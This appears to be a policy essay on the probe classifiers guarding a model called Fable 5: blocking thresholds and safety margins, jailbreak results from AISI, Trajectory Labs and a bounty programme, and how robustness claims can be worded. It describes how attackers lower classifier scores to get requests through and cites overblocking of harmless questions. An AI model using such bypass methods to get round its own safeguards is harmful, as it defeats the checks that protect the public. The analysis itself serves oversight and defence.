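Suppose a probe scores harmful requests at about 0.9, routine security work at 0.5 and everyday coding at 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 would separate the harmful requests from the rest, but the developer sets it at 0.3 to leave a margin. An attacker then finds a disguise that lowers any score by 0.3. A harmful request drops to 0.6, which is still blocked but would have passed at a threshold of 0.7. A request for routine security work drops to 0.2 and passes. The attacker has bypassed the safeguard but gained only help with routine work that the developer was blocking as a precaution.

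A larger margin therefore makes harmful bypasses rarer and trivial ones more common. An official who hears only that someone has jailbroken a model can't tell whether the bypass was harmful or trivial, which is one reason Anthropic proposed its severity scale. Even with the margin in the example, an attacker who can lower scores by more than 0.6 gets harmful requests through.

Anthropic places the Amazon bypass within the margin, which seems right for finding known vulnerabilities. The exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because Anthropic's later guide to the classifiers lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category the company intends to block in its own right. The demonstration probably did no harm, since Haiku 4.5 could write it too, but the classifiers still seem to have let through a kind of output they were meant to block.

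The safety margin also blocks harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in launch week the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic did not publish miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't judge how much protection was lost by narrowing the margin. A developer that narrowed its margin only because nothing had gone wrong would be taking more risk because it felt protected, as Peltzman's drivers did.

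### The premises applied to Fable 5

Anthropic's system card supports the first premise. Testers at the UK's AISI needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. Adapting the method to the launch version took five days. Neither group had found a universal jailbreak for long tasks.

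The second premise has less support. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, says that officials soon doubted whether the protections were as strong as Anthropic had claimed. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. That is only the first premise, and it doesn't establish how much an adversary would gain. Anthropic did treat its safeguards as grounds for a release, but it had tested them at length and published many of their weaknesses, so it is hard to show that its confidence exceeded its evidence.

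There is good evidence for half of the third premise. Anthropic had made general access to Mythos-level abilities conditional on safeguards. It said in August that starting with a very broad biology classifier, instead of waiting for a more precise one, had let it release Fable 5 earlier by weeks or months. There is no sign that it spent less on other safeguards. In the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards, and it began requiring 30-day storage of business customers' data so that it could investigate attacks.

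However, the safeguards as a whole, rather than the probe alone, made the release possible. Anthropic could have run the language-model classifier on all traffic without the probe, at a higher cost. If it would still have released Fable 5, the probe saved money without affecting the decision, and $t$ in the formula is close to zero for the probe even if it is close to one for the whole system.

The episode provides no evidence for the fourth premise. Weaker models could also produce the outputs that Anthropic and outside experts described. But the public had access for only three days before the suspension, and attackers who succeeded had no reason to report it, so the absence of known harm proves little.

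The most encouraging result for supporters of probes comes from a test with Anthropic's automated attacker, which could restart or rewind a conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This shows that the complete system helps against one kind of persistent attacker, but it is unknown how much of that benefit came from the probe.

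### Claims a developer can defend

A developer can defend a claim about a safeguard if the claim specifies who attacked which system, for how long, and what they failed to do. Calling a safeguard "robust" specifies none of this. Other people can also drop the conditions from a precise claim when they repeat it, as happened with Fable 5.

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 said that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, the public part of the programme, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, targeted Opus 4.8. That model's safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's but a different probe, trained on the same data for Opus 4.8. The private part did target Fable 5 and received 2,000 submissions, which would represent about 20 hours of testing at the public part's rate of 100 attempts an hour.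 CyberScoop then reported that Anthropic had subjected Fable 5 to 1,000 hours of testing.

If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, 1,000 hours without one means, at 95% confidence, that the average search takes at least 334 hours, while 20 hours without one supports a lower bound of only about 7 hours. Participants couldn't use Anthropic's programming interface to automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, so neither bound applies to attackers who can. Testing also took place outside the bounty programme. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing in total, including work by governments, private firms and Anthropic's own staff.

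| Claim about Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Evidence | Can the developer defend it? |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bounty programme | About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Yes, if it names the model that people attacked |
| An automated attacker completed 5% of tasks | Internal test on short, mostly simple tasks | Yes, for that attacker and those tasks |
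| Top experts should need several days of continuous attack | AISI's partial success in about two days, five days' work by Trajectory Labs | Only if it defines what counts as success |
| More effective than the safeguards on any earlier model | Better results than some other models in some tests | Only for the models and attacks compared |
| Robust enough for general release | All of the above and a judgement about acceptable risk | Only if it states how much risk it accepts |

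In the same statement, Anthropic cited users' complaints about overblocking as a sign of strong safeguards. Such complaints show that the blocking threshold is low, which helps against attackers who can disguise a request just enough to lower its score slightly. They don't show whether the safeguards would stop attackers who can lower the score much further.

The two main papers on production probes, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also differ in how they word their claims. Cunningham and colleagues can defend their report of what about 1,700 hours of red-teaming found, but not their description of the production design as the most robust of the four they tested. Kramár and colleagues say their best probes perform comparably to language models, which is true for their weighted error but not for every kind of attack. They are more cautious than Cunningham and colleagues about adaptive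 attackers, but a customer who knew only their paper's title, which includes the phrase "production-ready", would miss that caution.

### Matching confidence to the evidence

If people overestimate a probe, its developer can keep it and inform them better by publishing its limits, letting outsiders test it, and making separate claims about how well it stops casual and determined attackers. Developers already do some of this. People who know roughly what a probe stops have less reason to treat it as proof of low risk, and the second premise then fails.

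Anthropic states in the system card that it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and it lists the weaknesses of its bounty programme. But it does not report how often Fable 5's probe misses an attack or how the system performs without the probe, so readers can't work out how much the system depends on it. Kramár and colleagues publish miss rates for each type of attack, but only for the probes in their study, not for the live service.

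Outside testing is also common. In addition to the tests by AISI and Trajectory Labs, the firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying and failing to get help with ransomware, and the firm ALICE completed none of the tasks it received. But these private testers mostly worked on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time its testers needed did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

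Separate claims for different attackers are less developed. The system card does contain the material for them:

- For someone who makes no effort to hide, the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a test of exploit-writing, on average after 27 turns.
- For someone who copies a known jailbreak, an unnamed outside partner tried 30 public techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
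- For top experts, Anthropic expects the safeguards to last several days.
- For a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt, Anthropic sees a "significant chance" of access to the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

No classifier, with or without a probe, can help once someone has stolen the weights. These four statements would give an official a much better idea of the risk than a single verdict, but they are scattered through a document over 300 pages long. The launch post has some of the caveats, including AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but its first sentence calls Fable 5 "safe for general use".

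Developers could also say in advance what finding would make them withdraw a model. Anthropic has promised to start work on mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. It has not said how severe a jailbreak would have to be for it to take a model offline. In June neither the company nor the government had such a rule, and they argued about it by telephone against a deadline. Senator Mark Warner, who favours stricter oversight of AI, criticised the government's decision for this reason and told CyberScoop that Congress should set transparent and predictable rules for testing and approving the most advanced models.
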